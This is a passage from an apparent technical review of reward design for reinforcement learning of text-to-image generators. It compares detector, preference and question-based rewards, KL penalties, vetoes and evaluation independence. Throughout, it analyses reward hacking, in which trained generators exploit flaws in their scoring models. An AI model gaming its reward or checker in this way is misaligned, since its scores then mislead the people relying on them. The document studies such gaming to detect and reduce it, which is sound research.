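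Each reward mostly improved the scores that resembled it. Training on the detector or the alignment model raised those models' scores but lowered scores for human preference, aesthetics and technical image quality. Training on HPSv2 raised the preference and aesthetic scores but made the images less faithful to their prompts, and its scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward. The combined reward gave steadier but smaller gains.

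Training with HPSv2 as the reward produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours. Training with the detector or the alignment model produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and realism. Objects are probably easier to detect in a plain scene because it contains less that could hide them or be mistaken for them. The detector's answers may all be correct in such scenes, but the reward gives no credit for a rich background.

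Distorted objects appeared under every reward. Hong and colleagues show misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether the rewards penalised such faults, they collected 202 pairs of images. Each pair came from the same prompt, but only one image had visible distortions. A reward earned one point for scoring the undistorted image higher and half a point for a tie.

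| Scoring model | Clean image higher | Tie | Distorted image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (detector) | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM (alignment model) | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPSv2 (preference) | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA (technical quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward (preference) | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |

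The detector and the alignment model are about as accurate as HPSv2, but for a different reason. They gave both images the same score in most pairs, and usually favoured the clean image when the scores differed. The detector, for example, chose correctly in 46 of the 59 pairs where its scores differed. Its main fault is therefore that it does not check for distortion, since a distorted racket can still be recognisable as a racket. HPSv2 never gave tied scores, but its choices were little better than chance. If both images from a pair appeared in a training group, the detector would usually reward them equally, while HPSv2 would often reward the distorted one more.

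This comparison does not show that training caused the distortions, because the examples compare trained generators only with one another, and Janus-Pro may have had some of the faults before training. Hong and colleagues also report that no existing reward meaningfully raised a score for freedom from distortion. When GPT-4o rated realism on the WISE benchmark, the smaller model scored higher after training with each of the three rewards. The larger model's realism score fell under HPSv2 and the detector but rose under the alignment reward. The simpler scenes and the falling scores on other measures are better evidence of reward hacking than the distortions alone.

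Janus-Pro is autoregressive, so its faults may differ from those of diffusion and flow models. The result from the 202 pairs depends less on how the generator works, because the pairs test the scoring models directly.

### What the KL penalty protects

*Flow-GRPO* provides the clearest evidence from a flow model. Liu and colleagues compared SD3.5-M with and without the KL penalty, for both the OCR reward and GenEval's detector. They measured image quality on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts, so the results also show whether damage spread beyond the training tasks. DeQA measures technical faults such as distortion and damaged texture.

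| Training | Task score | DeQA | Aesthetic Score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 (GenEval), 0.59 (text) | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| GenEval reward, no penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| GenEval reward, with penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| OCR reward, no penalty | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| OCR reward, with penalty | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |

The OCR reward did less damage than the GenEval reward, but the pattern was the same. With the penalty, the score from ImageReward, a preference model that also considers the prompt, even rose above its starting value.

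A simplified calculation suggests why the penalty works so well here. Suppose training finds the exact optimum of the reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence between the trained and original generators' images. For two images $x$ and $y$ from the same prompt, the optimum satisfies

$$\frac{p^*(x)}{p^*(y)}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}\;e^{(R(x)-R(y))/\beta},$$

where $p^*$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities under the optimal and original generators, and $R$ is the reward. If a sharp picture of four giraffes and a blurred one earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and their relative frequency stays as it was. Without the penalty, the objective is indifferent between them, so the blurred picture can become more common as a side effect of other changes.

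By the same formula, if writing "six" in a picture raises the reward by 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.1, then even with the penalty, an image with the writing becomes $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as common relative to one without it. The penalty does not correct a checker's wrong answer or remove faults that the original generator already had. Real training only approximates this optimum, partly because GRPO rescales the reward within each group.

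DeQA scored the distorted image higher in nearly half of Hong and colleagues' pairs, so a DeQA score of 4.01 is good evidence against blur and damaged texture but weak evidence against malformed limbs or rackets. Those pairs may not represent SD3.5-M's mistakes, but people would need to look at the model's images to rule out such distortions.

Liu and colleagues also found that when they trained on PickScore without the penalty, the images converged on one style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures for the same prompt. DeQA still rose slightly, from 4.07 to 4.16. Training with the penalty preserved variety and lowered PickScore only slightly, from 23.41 to 23.31. A question list would have the same weakness as PickScore, because the checker scores each image separately and would give every copy of a correct picture a perfect score.

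### The cost of the penalty, and stopping early

The penalty slows training, especially early on, because it limits useful changes as well as harmful ones. It also requires a prediction from the frozen reference model at every training step. Its strength must be tuned for each reward. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04 for the detector and OCR rewards and to 0.01 for PickScore to keep the divergence small and nearly constant, but they still report occasional reward hacking on certain prompts.

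Stopping training early is simpler. For each method, Black and colleagues looked through the saved versions of the generator and used the last one before its images began to deteriorate. They did not use a KL penalty, and cited research on language models suggesting that it may achieve no more than stopping early.

In the Flow-GRPO experiments with the detector reward, stopping the unpenalised run earlier might have preserved image quality, but the GenEval score would have been lower. The run with the penalty eventually matched the unpenalised run's score and kept its image quality, though it took longer to train. This result comes from one generator.

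Images for different prompts can also start to deteriorate at different times, so no single stopping point suits every prompt. In another experiment, Black and colleagues trained one generator on four prompts with ImageReward and tracked a separate aesthetic score. The score for "four wolves in the park" began to fall within 25,000 reward calculations, when no other prompt showed clear damage. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) objects more broadly that stopping early avoids the collapse without removing its cause. The reward still favours the same faults, which can return if training continues.

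### Adding a question about distortions

Hong and colleagues tried to add one missing question with ArtifactReward, which uses a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to check whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is calculated like the yes-probability, but for the answer "no". The reward does not use the prompt, so the question is the same for every image.

A program improves the wording of the question given to the vision-language model, without retraining the model. It starts from a one-line question and uses about 200 images labelled as clean or distorted. In each round, the program finds images that the model gets wrong with the current wording, and a language model proposes reasons for the errors and rewrites the instruction. The program then keeps the versions with which the vision-language model assigns the highest probability to the correct labels. One resulting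 instruction mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes a direction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

On the 202 pairs, ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher 161 times, tied twice and scored the distorted image higher 39 times. Its accuracy of 0.80 is well above the 0.68 of ImageReward, the best existing score, but is too high if some of those images also helped to refine the instruction. The generator could also learn to exploit ArtifactReward's errors, which occurred in nearly one pair in five.

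Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each training reward. The table shows how GPT-4o rated the resulting images on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require general knowledge. For example, a prompt for traditional Mid-Autumn Festival food should produce mooncakes. Each cell gives the rating with the original reward, then the rating with ArtifactReward added.

| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
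|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPSv2 | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.61 → 0.55 | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.65 → 0.58 |
| Detector | 0.41 → 0.56 | 0.44 → 0.51 | 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.54 → 0.55 |
| Alignment model | 0.48 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.60 → 0.58 |
| HPSv2 and detector | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.68 → 0.59 |

Realism rose in every comparison. For both model sizes, the gain was largest or nearly largest where the original reward had produced the least realistic images. The aesthetic rating fell whenever the reward included HPSv2. Hong and colleagues attribute this to less saturated colours, which seems plausible because HPSv2 had produced the most saturated images. Ratings of whether the image showed what the prompt required changed little, by at most 0.03.

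GPT-4o is a different model from the one behind ArtifactReward, so these gains are more convincing than a rise in ArtifactReward's own score would be. A feature that misleads both models could still inflate the ratings, so human comparisons of the trained generators would be stronger evidence. The method needs only a few hundred labelled images, so it is easy to repeat for a new kind of distortion, but someone has to notice the distortion first.

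### Are separate questions harder to exploit?

Asking separate questions should help against cheating. With 18 questions, one wrong "yes" adds only 0.056 to the reward, while a trick that misleads a judge giving a single overall score could raise the whole reward. Separate answers also make faults easier to find. If almost every image suddenly passes the counting question, a developer can look at those images and replace the checker for that question alone.

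The group-relative advantage magnifies small differences in score, so a single wrong "yes" can count for a lot when the other images in the group score alike. The same judge usually answers all the questions, so one trick may work on several of them. Splitting the prompt into questions does not make the judge more accurate, although an overall score from the same judge could be just as vulnerable.

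Question lists can also reward pictures that are too literal. Ban and colleagues describe a prompt for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. After training on questions plus a preference reward, FLUX.2-dev added a solid wooden toy horse on the table. A solid toy is easier to recognise than a shape in the steam, so it is more likely to earn a "yes" to a question about whether toys are present. Constraint questions, which check for unwanted additions, are one response.

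Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on their question-based reward alone and, in separate runs, on a preference reward alone. Two vision-language models compared each trained generator with the original on 1,000 prompts. A win rate of 0.5 means no overall difference.

| Training reward | Win rate, Gemini-3.5-flash | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 0.366 | 0.367 |
| Arena's preference model only | 0.507 | 0.417 |
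| PickScore only | 0.461 | 0.517 |

Training on questions alone made the generator clearly worse overall, even in the best of five saved versions. The images lost detail and sometimes dropped requested styles and scenery. The lost detail could be explained by the lack of a question about it, but the dropped styles are harder to explain because the lists were supposed to cover style. The judge may have accepted images in the wrong style, or one failed question may have lowered the reward too little. Ban and colleagues' training settings include a small KL penalty, which evidently was not enough to prevent the damage.

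The preference rewards did better in all four comparisons, three by a wide margin and one by 0.05. This does not show that they are harder to exploit, because the comparisons measured overall preference, which is close to what those rewards are designed to predict. Training on them also led to generic decoration and missing content, and the reward scores kept rising after actual quality had levelled off and begun to fall. On Ideogram-4, training with a preference reward and an added OCR reward gave win rates of only 0.27 to 0.40. Ban and colleagues did not train that generator on questions alone, and all their results come from a single random seed.

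Adding the two rewards did not remove the problem either. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of their best generator trained on preference, faithfulness and constraint rewards. The recurring faults were garbled writing that the prompt had not requested and photorealism where the prompt had asked for another style. One image had meaningless letters on a napkin. Another looked like a photograph, although the prompt had asked for the style of the children's illustrator Elsa Beskow. Ban and colleagues treat both faults as exploits of the preference reward and use vetoes to suppress them. Unlike the captions in the turtle images, the garbled writing did not help the generator pass a question about the prompt.

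Training on a poor overall score can also fail without the generator exploiting it. Liu and colleagues compared PromptEcho, which uses a judge model's probabilities as the reward, with written ratings from the same judge. On 2,000 detailed prompts, Z-Image trained on the ratings beat the original model in 28.0 per cent of comparisons, lost 31.3 per cent and tied the rest. When trained on the probabilities, it won 61.5 per cent and lost 34.7 per cent. The judge often gave images the same rating, so the weak result probably reflects a lack of useful signal more than reward hacking. The comparisons covered only how well the images followed the prompt, so they could not show whether either reward reduced detail or realism.

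These experiments measure the quality of the final images, not how often training led the judge to give wrong answers. To measure that, people would have to answer the same questions as the judge about images from before and after training. If, for example, the judge accepted one unmet requirement in six before training and one in three afterwards, the generator would have learned to produce images that mislead the judge. The accuracy test in *Arena-T2I Hard* does not measure this either, because its images came from a generator that had not been trained against the judges.

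## How is faithfulness combined with visual quality?

Training FLUX.2-dev on a question-based reward alone made it worse overall, while training it on a preference reward alone led it to leave out requested content. Developers therefore often train on both rewards at once. The two partly conflict, and the formula that combines them determines how much each counts.

### What each reward does to the other

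In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues fine-tuned SD3.5-M for 1,000 steps on 10,000 prompts from Arena users, using a single reward in each run, and tracked all the rewards on 1,000 other prompts. They ran similar experiments on FLUX.1 dev for 1,250 steps and added a run that used both the questions and PickScore as rewards.

| Generator | Training reward | Change in faithfulness | Change in preference reward |
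|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | HPSv3 | about −14% | HPSv3 +33% |
| SD3.5-M | Questions | +8% | No gain in PickScore or HPSv3 |
| FLUX.1 dev | Questions | +6.8% | PickScore −2.5% |
| FLUX.1 dev | Questions and PickScore | +10.5% | PickScore +3.5% |

Faithfulness is the share of requirements met, so a fall of 14 per cent means that SD3.5-M met about one-seventh fewer requirements than before. HPSv3 has no natural zero, so its rise is harder to interpret. The loss of faithfulness is surprising because HPSv3's annotators followed guidelines that covered faithfulness as well as looks. The conflict was much weaker on FLUX.1 dev, where training on PickScore alone lowered faithfulness by only 1.1 per cent.

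Training on the questions and PickScore together raised faithfulness more than training on the questions alone. Ban and colleagues used no KL penalty on FLUX.1 dev, so PickScore may have partly replaced it by keeping objects clear enough for the judge to recognise. The difference could also be due to chance, since there was only one run of each kind. Ban and colleagues also measured faithfulness with the same reward they used for training, so some of the gain could come from images that happen to suit its judge.

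### Averaging several rewards

An earlier approach was to average different kinds of rewards. *T2I-R1* (Jiang, Guo et al., 2025) trained the autoregressive generator Janus-Pro on the plain mean of three scores: one from a preference model, one from an object detector, and the average probability of a "yes" answer to short questions such as "a red dog?". Combining them covered more aspects of the image and was meant to make any single reward harder to exploit.

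They also tried other combinations, including some with an alignment model that evaluates the whole prompt at once. They asked people to rate the visual quality of four trained versions. The colour and position scores come from T2I-CompBench, and higher is better in every column.

| Training reward | Colour | Position | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.636 | 0.206 | not rated |
| Questions | 0.817 | 0.297 | 0.218 |
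| Alignment model | 0.782 | 0.330 | 1.775 |
| Preference and detector | 0.821 | 0.319 | 1.942 |
| Preference, detector and questions | 0.813 | 0.338 | 2.063 |
| All four | 0.760 | 0.280 | not rated |

Training on questions alone improved colours as much as training on the three-part mixture, but people rated the resulting pictures far lower. Pictures from the version trained on the alignment model alone also looked good, so visual quality doesn't depend on having a preference model. Adding more rewards didn't always help, since the mixture of all four scored lower than the mixture of three on both colour and position.

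### When one reward outweighs the other

Adding or averaging the rewards gives the most influence to the one that varies most among images generated from the same prompt. For example, if four images have preference scores ranging from 7 to 10, those scores differ by up to 3 points, while the share of requirements met can differ by at most 1. The preference score therefore has more influence on the combined reward.

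| Image | Requirements met | Preference score | Advantage from the sum | Advantage with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 8 | −0.25 | +0.97 |
| B | 0.75 | 9 | +0.49 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.50 | 10 | +1.23 | −0.07 |
| D | 0.75 | 7 | −1.48 | −1.34 |

The sum ranks the images in the same order as the preference score. Training would therefore discourage image A, the only one that meets every requirement, and encourage image C the most, though it meets only half of them. The preference scores have a standard deviation of 1.12, compared with 0.18 for the shares, so a typical difference in preference changes the sum about six times as much as a typical difference in faithfulness.

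The last column normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

$$A_i=\frac{f_i-\text{mean}(f)}{\text{std}(f)}+\frac{p_i-\text{mean}(p)}{\text{std}(p)},$$

where $f_i$ is the share of requirements that image $i$ meets and $p_i$ is its preference score. Image A now ranks first and image C falls slightly below zero. Multiplying faithfulness by 6.3 before adding would rank these four images the same way, but the right multiplier differs between prompts and changes during training. Separate normalisation in effect recalculates it for every group.

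This method is called GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization). Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) developed it in *GDPO* for a related problem in language models. Suppose two answers to a question are each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards, and the first answer scores 0 on both. Ordinary GRPO gives the second answer the same advantage whether it scores 1 on one reward or on both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. If each reward is normalised separately, scoring 1 on both gives twice the advantage of scoring 1 on only one.

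GDPO then normalises the summed advantages again across the whole batch, so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Leaving this step out sometimes made training fail. In five training runs on a task that required calling software tools, GDPO raised a small model's average accuracy to 32.8 per cent, compared with 30.2 for GRPO. GDPO's own experiments all used language models, but the method has since been applied to image generation. *APE* (2026), for example, uses it to train a model that rewrites prompts for image generators, with a VLM scoring several test points.

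For images, the evidence for normalising each reward separately is mixed. In the SD3.5-M comparison described earlier, it scored only slightly higher than a raw sum overall, and lower on faithfulness. The lower faithfulness may be due to a difference in spread. If PickScore, as scaled in that experiment, varied less than the share of "yes" answers, the raw sum would have given more weight to faithfulness, and normalising would have shifted weight towards visual quality.

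Giving two rewards equal spread also doesn't make them equally easy to learn. Liu and colleagues trained language models to solve mathematics problems within a length limit. One model learned to keep its answers short within about 100 training steps, but its accuracy fell at first. On a larger model, halving the weight of the length reward hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this rule raised the larger model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, though more answers exceeded the limit. An image generator may likewise learn to make pictures attractive more easily than it learns to make them correct.

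### Two rewards against one

Ban and colleagues trained SD3.5-M using GDPO, with both the questions and PickScore as rewards. They then asked people and Gemini-3-flash to choose between its images and those of six other models. The percentages show how often the judges chose its images.

| Opponent | Human votes | Gemini-3-flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original SD3.5-M | 55.9% of 760 | 60.9% |
| Trained on PickScore | 56.2% of 274 | 59.8% |
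| Trained on HPSv3 | 63.0% of 189 | 77.3% |
| Fine-tuned on its own best images | 64.9% of 211 | 74.2% |
| Trained on four preference rewards | 70.2% of 242 | 71.7% |
| Trained on ImageReward | 95.5% of 223 | 77.5% |

The comparison with the PickScore model is the best test of what the questions add, because both models trained on PickScore. The 56.2 per cent vote share has a 95 per cent margin of error of about six points, so the lead is barely distinguishable from a tie. The lead over the original model is also modest, but statistically firmer. Ban and colleagues collected 496 of the 760 votes for that comparison in a second round, after the first round showed it was the closest contest.

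The model fine-tuned on its own best images used the same two signals to select those images. The generator made eight images per prompt, and a program discarded those below the median on either PickScore or faithfulness, then kept the most faithful of the rest for ordinary training. Three rounds of this did worse than reinforcement learning, so having both signals isn't enough to produce a strong result.

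Adding more rewards isn't enough either. When Gemini judged the images, SD3.5-M trained on four preference rewards beat the original model in only 38.2 per cent of comparisons. FLUX.1 dev trained on the same mixture performed about as well as the original, winning 51.0 per cent. The four rewards overlapped considerably, whereas the questions add information that PickScore largely lacks.

Replacing the prompt-specific questions with 15 fixed ones, such as whether the key objects are present, weakened the combined reward. The version with prompt-specific questions won 53.4 per cent of comparisons overall and 62.1 per cent on faithfulness, although the faithfulness figure again comes from keyword searches.

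Questions can also cover visual quality. Ban and colleagues replaced PickScore, a preference model, with about ten questions per prompt on qualities such as lighting and composition. The PickScore version won overall by 51.7 to 48.3 per cent, a difference within sampling error, but lost on faithfulness by 39.7 to 60.3 per cent. The extra questions took roughly ten times as much computation, a practical reason to keep PickScore.

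### Preference, faithfulness and unwanted additions

The recipe Ban and colleagues published in October 2026 adds several parts to this pair of rewards. Its preference model is a 27-billion-parameter VLM with one extra layer that outputs a score. The model was trained on about five million votes that Arena users cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. The same logistic formula that *AutoRubric-T2I* uses converts the difference between two images' scores into the probability that a voter prefers one to the other.

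To test whether so many votes were necessary, Ban and colleagues used earlier versions of the preference model to train FLUX.2-dev. The trained generator's win rate against the original was 0.537 when the preference model had seen about 10,000 votes, 0.607 after 100,000, 0.611 after 500,000 and 0.642 after the full set. Most of the improvement came from the first 100,000 votes.

The faithfulness questions come from the method of *Arena-T2I Hard*, so they cover only whether requested things are present. Separate constraint questions cover things that should be absent. For the mandala colouring page, one constraint question is whether the background is plain white with nothing else added, and another is whether the image is free of prominent objects or decorations that the prompt didn't request. The constraint reward is again the share of "yes" answers.

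Some constraint questions repeat requirements from the faithfulness list. The first one for the mandala page covers portrait orientation, symmetry, moons, skulls, cassettes, keys and repeating patterns. Adding constraint questions therefore also gives some faithfulness requirements extra weight, so any improvement may not come entirely from discouraging additions to the image.

### When should additions count against an image?

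Many users welcome details they didn't ask for, which might include flowers beside a country road in an Impressionist style. But someone who requests a spaceship with no background wants only the spaceship. Ban and colleagues therefore use Gemini 3.1 Pro to label each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and apply the constraint reward only to strict prompts. Gemini labelled 3,140 of the 10,000 training prompts as strict.

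Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts to check Gemini's labels. In 89.5 per cent of cases, they agreed with Gemini on whether the prompt was strict. But they considered 20 of the 120 prompts that Gemini labelled strict to be neutral or open. For about one in six prompts labelled strict, the reward may therefore discourage details that the user would have accepted.

The table shows win rates against the original FLUX.2-dev on 1,000 Arena prompts, with 95 per cent intervals where available. All the runs used Arena's preference model.

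| Rewards used in training | Gemini-3.5-flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 0.507 (0.480–0.533) | 0.417 (0.394–0.441) |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Preference, faithfulness, and constraints on all prompts | 0.605 (0.580–0.630) | 0.556 |
| Preference, faithfulness, and constraints on strict prompts | 0.642 (0.617–0.666) | 0.561 (0.539–0.584) |

In Gemini's evaluation, constraint questions helped mainly when they were limited to strict prompts. GPT-5.4's evaluation showed almost no difference between the last three versions. With PickScore as the preference reward, the version without constraint questions scored 0.577 with Gemini and 0.537 with GPT-5.4. The version that used them on all prompts scored 0.520 and 0.499, and the version that used them only on strict prompts scored 0.581 and 0.611.

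Limiting the constraints is therefore clearly better than applying them to every prompt, at least with PickScore. For example, constraining every prompt turned one image's detailed background flat white. It is less certain that limited constraints are better than none, since the gains range from 0.004 to 0.074. Ban and colleagues report larger gains of 7.1 and 4.9 percentage points under Gemini, but these match the gains of their final model, which also includes later additions. On 791 prompts from a different collection, the gain was only 0.007.

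### Why the veto works in one direction

Ban and colleagues found garbled lettering and unwanted photorealism in the trained generator's images, so they built a detector for each fault. To detect garbled lettering, the VLM judge assesses a single image. To detect unwanted photorealism, it compares the new image with one from the original generator and picks the one that looks more like a photograph. The judge sees the pair in both orders because VLMs may favour whichever image comes first. The photorealism detector is used only when the prompt specifies a style other than photography.

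The program doesn't add the detectors' answers to the reward. It uses them to cancel the preference reward when that reward is positive:

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z,0).$$

Here $z$ is the image's preference reward after normalisation, and $v$ is 1 if an applicable detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. If a detector finds meaningless letters on a napkin in an attractive image with a preference reward of 1.2, the reward drops to 0. An unattractive image with a reward of −0.8 stays at −0.8 with or without the letters.

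If the veto also cancelled negative rewards, garbled text would raise the unattractive image's reward from −0.8 to 0, so the generator could gain from the fault that the detector should discourage. A bonus for every clean image would let the generator earn reward for otherwise poor images by passing the detectors' checks, for example by avoiding lettering altogether.

The veto leaves some incentive to fool the detectors. If the judge misses the garbled text in the attractive image, the image keeps its reward of 1.2, though this is no more than the preference model would have given it without any detector. The veto also doesn't affect the faithfulness or constraint rewards, so an image with a detected fault can still have a positive total.

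In a direct comparison, the veto did much better than an added bonus. With Arena's preference model, the win rates as judged by Gemini were 0.635 for the veto (0.609–0.660) and 0.526 for the bonus (0.499–0.553). With PickScore, they were 0.571 and 0.419. The veto also did better with both preference models when GPT-5.4 was the judge.

The veto wasn't clearly better than using no detectors. The same recipe scored slightly higher without them, at 0.642 with Arena's model and 0.581 with PickScore. With Arena's model, GPT-5.4 slightly preferred the veto version, but with PickScore it preferred the version without detectors. The veto did change which comparisons the generator won. Clean lettering accounted for 9 per cent of its wins with the veto, compared with 3 per cent without detectors, and faithfulness accounted for 16 per cent, compared with 9 per cent.

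### Combining the rewards and the models

Before adding the three rewards, the recipe normalises each one over the whole batch of 1,152 images, whereas GDPO does so within each group. A group whose images all meet nearly the same requirements therefore doesn't have its small differences magnified. The total is

$$R=\bar z_{\text{pref}}+z_{\text{faith}}+g\,z_{\text{constr}},$$

where $g$ is 1 for a strict prompt and 0 for any other. The three weights are equal, and Ban and colleagues did not tune them. The program then subtracts the mean of the image's group and passes the result to DiffusionNFT, the training method that works on finished images.

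A final step combines two trained generators, one trained with vetoes and one without. Training leaves the original network unchanged and learns a comparatively small set of adjustments to its weights, known as LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Ban and colleagues average the two sets:

$$\Delta W=\tfrac12\,\Delta W_1+\tfrac12\,\Delta W_2.$$

Averaging the two generators produces a single one that runs like any other and needs no further training. This made sense because the two often failed on different prompts. Against the original FLUX.2-dev, the version without vetoes clearly lost on 204 of 1,000 prompts and the version with vetoes on 234, but only 92 prompts were clear losses for both.

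The averaged generator reached a win rate of 0.660 (0.635–0.683) under Gemini with Arena's preference model, compared with 0.642 and 0.635 for the two generators it combines. With PickScore it reached 0.626, compared with 0.581 and 0.571. Under GPT-5.4, the gains over the better of the two were smaller, at about 0.01. Averaging two saved versions from a single training run did worse in all four comparisons, which supports the idea that the generators need to have learned different things.

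These win rates are probably a little too high, because Ban and colleagues saved five versions of each run and reported the one that Gemini rated best on the same 1,000 prompts. On the 791 prompts from elsewhere, which weren't used to choose the version, the averaged generator scored 0.601. In a smaller experiment with PickScore and only 1,000 training prompts, it still reached 0.615, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on privately held votes.

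### What people voted for

Ban and colleagues entered their generators in Arena's leaderboard, where users vote between two images without knowing which models made them. The leaderboard converts the votes into scores using the Elo rating system, which was borrowed from chess.

| Generator | Original | Trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1132.8 ± 14 | 1202 ± 13 | +69 |
| Ideogram-4 | 1204 ± 4 | 1224 ± 13 | +20 |

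Training raised FLUX.2-dev's Elo score by 69 points and Ideogram-4's by 20. On the usual Elo scale, a 69-point lead corresponds to winning about 60 per cent of direct comparisons, and a 20-point lead to about 53 per cent. If the errors in each pair of scores are independent, the uncertainty is ±19 points for FLUX.2-dev's gain and ±14 for Ideogram-4's. Both improvements are probably real, but Ideogram-4's could be very small. The trained Ideogram-4 ranked above every open model on the leaderboard in September 2026.

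Ban and several of his colleagues work for Arena Intelligence, the company that runs the leaderboard. Blind voting limits how much this can directly influence the result. But the preference model learned from votes on the same site, and the training prompts came from its users. The generators therefore had an unusual opportunity to learn what these voters like, and their scores may overstate the improvement other people would see. This advantage affects comparisons with the original generators as well as with competitors, because the originals had no such training.

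### How much did the questions contribute?

The effect of the questions can't be isolated from the leaderboard because no version trained on preference alone was included in the vote. For FLUX.2-dev, people voted on the original, a version trained on rewards for preference, faithfulness and limited constraints, and the final averaged version. The version trained on these three rewards scored 1190.3, so together they account for about 58 points of the 69-point gain. The remaining 12 points, from the vetoes and averaging, are within the margin of error.

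The VLM judges did compare such a version with the original. Adding the faithfulness questions raised the win rate in all four comparisons. With Arena's preference model, it rose by 8 percentage points under Gemini and 14 under GPT-5.4. With PickScore, it rose by 12 points under Gemini and 2 under GPT-5.4. On the 791 outside prompts, the questions added about 3 points.

Training improved Ideogram-4 when the reward included the questions and harmed it when they were left out. Training had damaged the lettering in its images, so Ban and colleagues added an OCR reward to every run. The figures below are win rates against the original model.

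| Rewards, in addition to OCR | Gemini, Arena's model | Gemini, PickScore | GPT-5.4, Arena's model | GPT-5.4, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 0.266 | 0.334 | 0.285 | 0.403 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.401 | 0.524 | 0.579 | 0.451 |
| Preference, faithfulness and limited constraints | 0.553 | 0.537 | 0.623 | 0.525 |

Only the version with both kinds of question beat the original in all four columns. With Arena's preference model, Gemini rated the version in the middle row clearly worse than the original, but GPT-5.4 rated it clearly better.

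Results from a competing recipe also suggest what the questions add. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev with the published multi-reward schedule for DiffusionNFT, which combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore and has separate stages for GenEval and OCR rewards. The resulting model won only 29.0% of comparisons under Gemini and 39.6% under GPT-5.4. That schedule checks objects and lettering only on prompts written for those tasks, while the Arena recipe uses questions to check the details of every training prompt. The two recipes also use different preference models and combine rewards differently, so the questions may explain only part of the gap.

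## How can one tell whether prompt-following really improved?

Training on a checker's answers almost always raises the score that the same checker gives. To see how much of the rise is real, suppose that a share $a$ of a generator's images match their prompts. The checker wrongly rejects a share $f$ of these and wrongly accepts a share $g$ of the rest. The measured score is then

$$s = a(1-f) + (1-a)g.$$

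Training can raise $s$ in three ways. The generator can produce more correct images (a higher $a$), draw correct images in a way the checker recognises more easily (a lower $f$), or draw wrong images that the checker accepts more often (a higher $g$). Only the first improves faithfulness.

In an invented example, a generator's images meet a share $a=0.70$ of the prompts' requirements. The checker wrongly rejects a share $f=0.15$ of the requirements that are met and wrongly accepts a share $g=0.10$ of those that are not, so the generator scores 0.625. Training raises $a$ to 0.85 but also changes $f$ to 0.02 and $g$ to 0.60. The score rises by 0.298 to 0.923, about twice the real gain of 0.15. A second checker whose error rates stayed at 0.15 and 0.10 would show a gain of 0.11, slightly below the real gain but much closer to it.

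Flow-GRPO's main GenEval result is the clearest case of this circularity, because the training prompts, the reward and the final score all came from GenEval. Liu and colleagues kept the test prompts out of the training set, as did *UniEvo-VL* (2026). This stops a generator from memorising the test, but it does not address changes in $f$ and $g$.

If training and testing use the same decomposer, the test can miss failures caused by the decomposer's omissions. For example, if it tends to leave out phrases such as "beside a sign", the generator gets no reward for following them in training, and its test score doesn't fall when it ignores them.

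### Degrees of independence

A test can differ from the training reward in its prompts, its checker or its list of requirements. New prompts help detect memorisation, a new checker helps detect whether the model learned to exploit the old one, and a new method of breaking prompts into questions can catch requirements the old method missed. A new benchmark usually changes all three. Blind human comparison avoids the automatic checker, but voters may favour attractive images unless they are asked specifically which image follows the prompt better.

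*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) scores images twice on the same questions, once with Qwen3-VL-8B and once with InternVL3.5-38B. A gain under both models is less likely to come from a quirk of one of them. However, the two models may make some of the same mistakes, and neither score covers anything the questions leave out.

The table places the main training studies on this scale. "New" means different from what the study used in training.

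| Training study | Test | Prompts | Checker | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, and Zheng and colleagues, detector reward | GenEval | Same style | Same | Same kinds |
| Liu and colleagues, detector reward | T2I-CompBench++ | New | New | New, with some of the same skills |
| Wang and colleagues, scene graphs | GenEval | New, similar content | Detector instead of LLaVA | New, similar kinds |
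| Feng and colleagues, ten criteria | GenEval | New | Detector instead of o4-mini | New, but the criteria were aimed at GenEval |
| Huang and colleagues, separate questions | TIIF-Bench | New, same task categories | Usually GPT-4o instead of Qwen3-VL | New |
| *OmniVerifier-C1* and *PromptEcho* | GenEval | New | Detector instead of a VLM | New |
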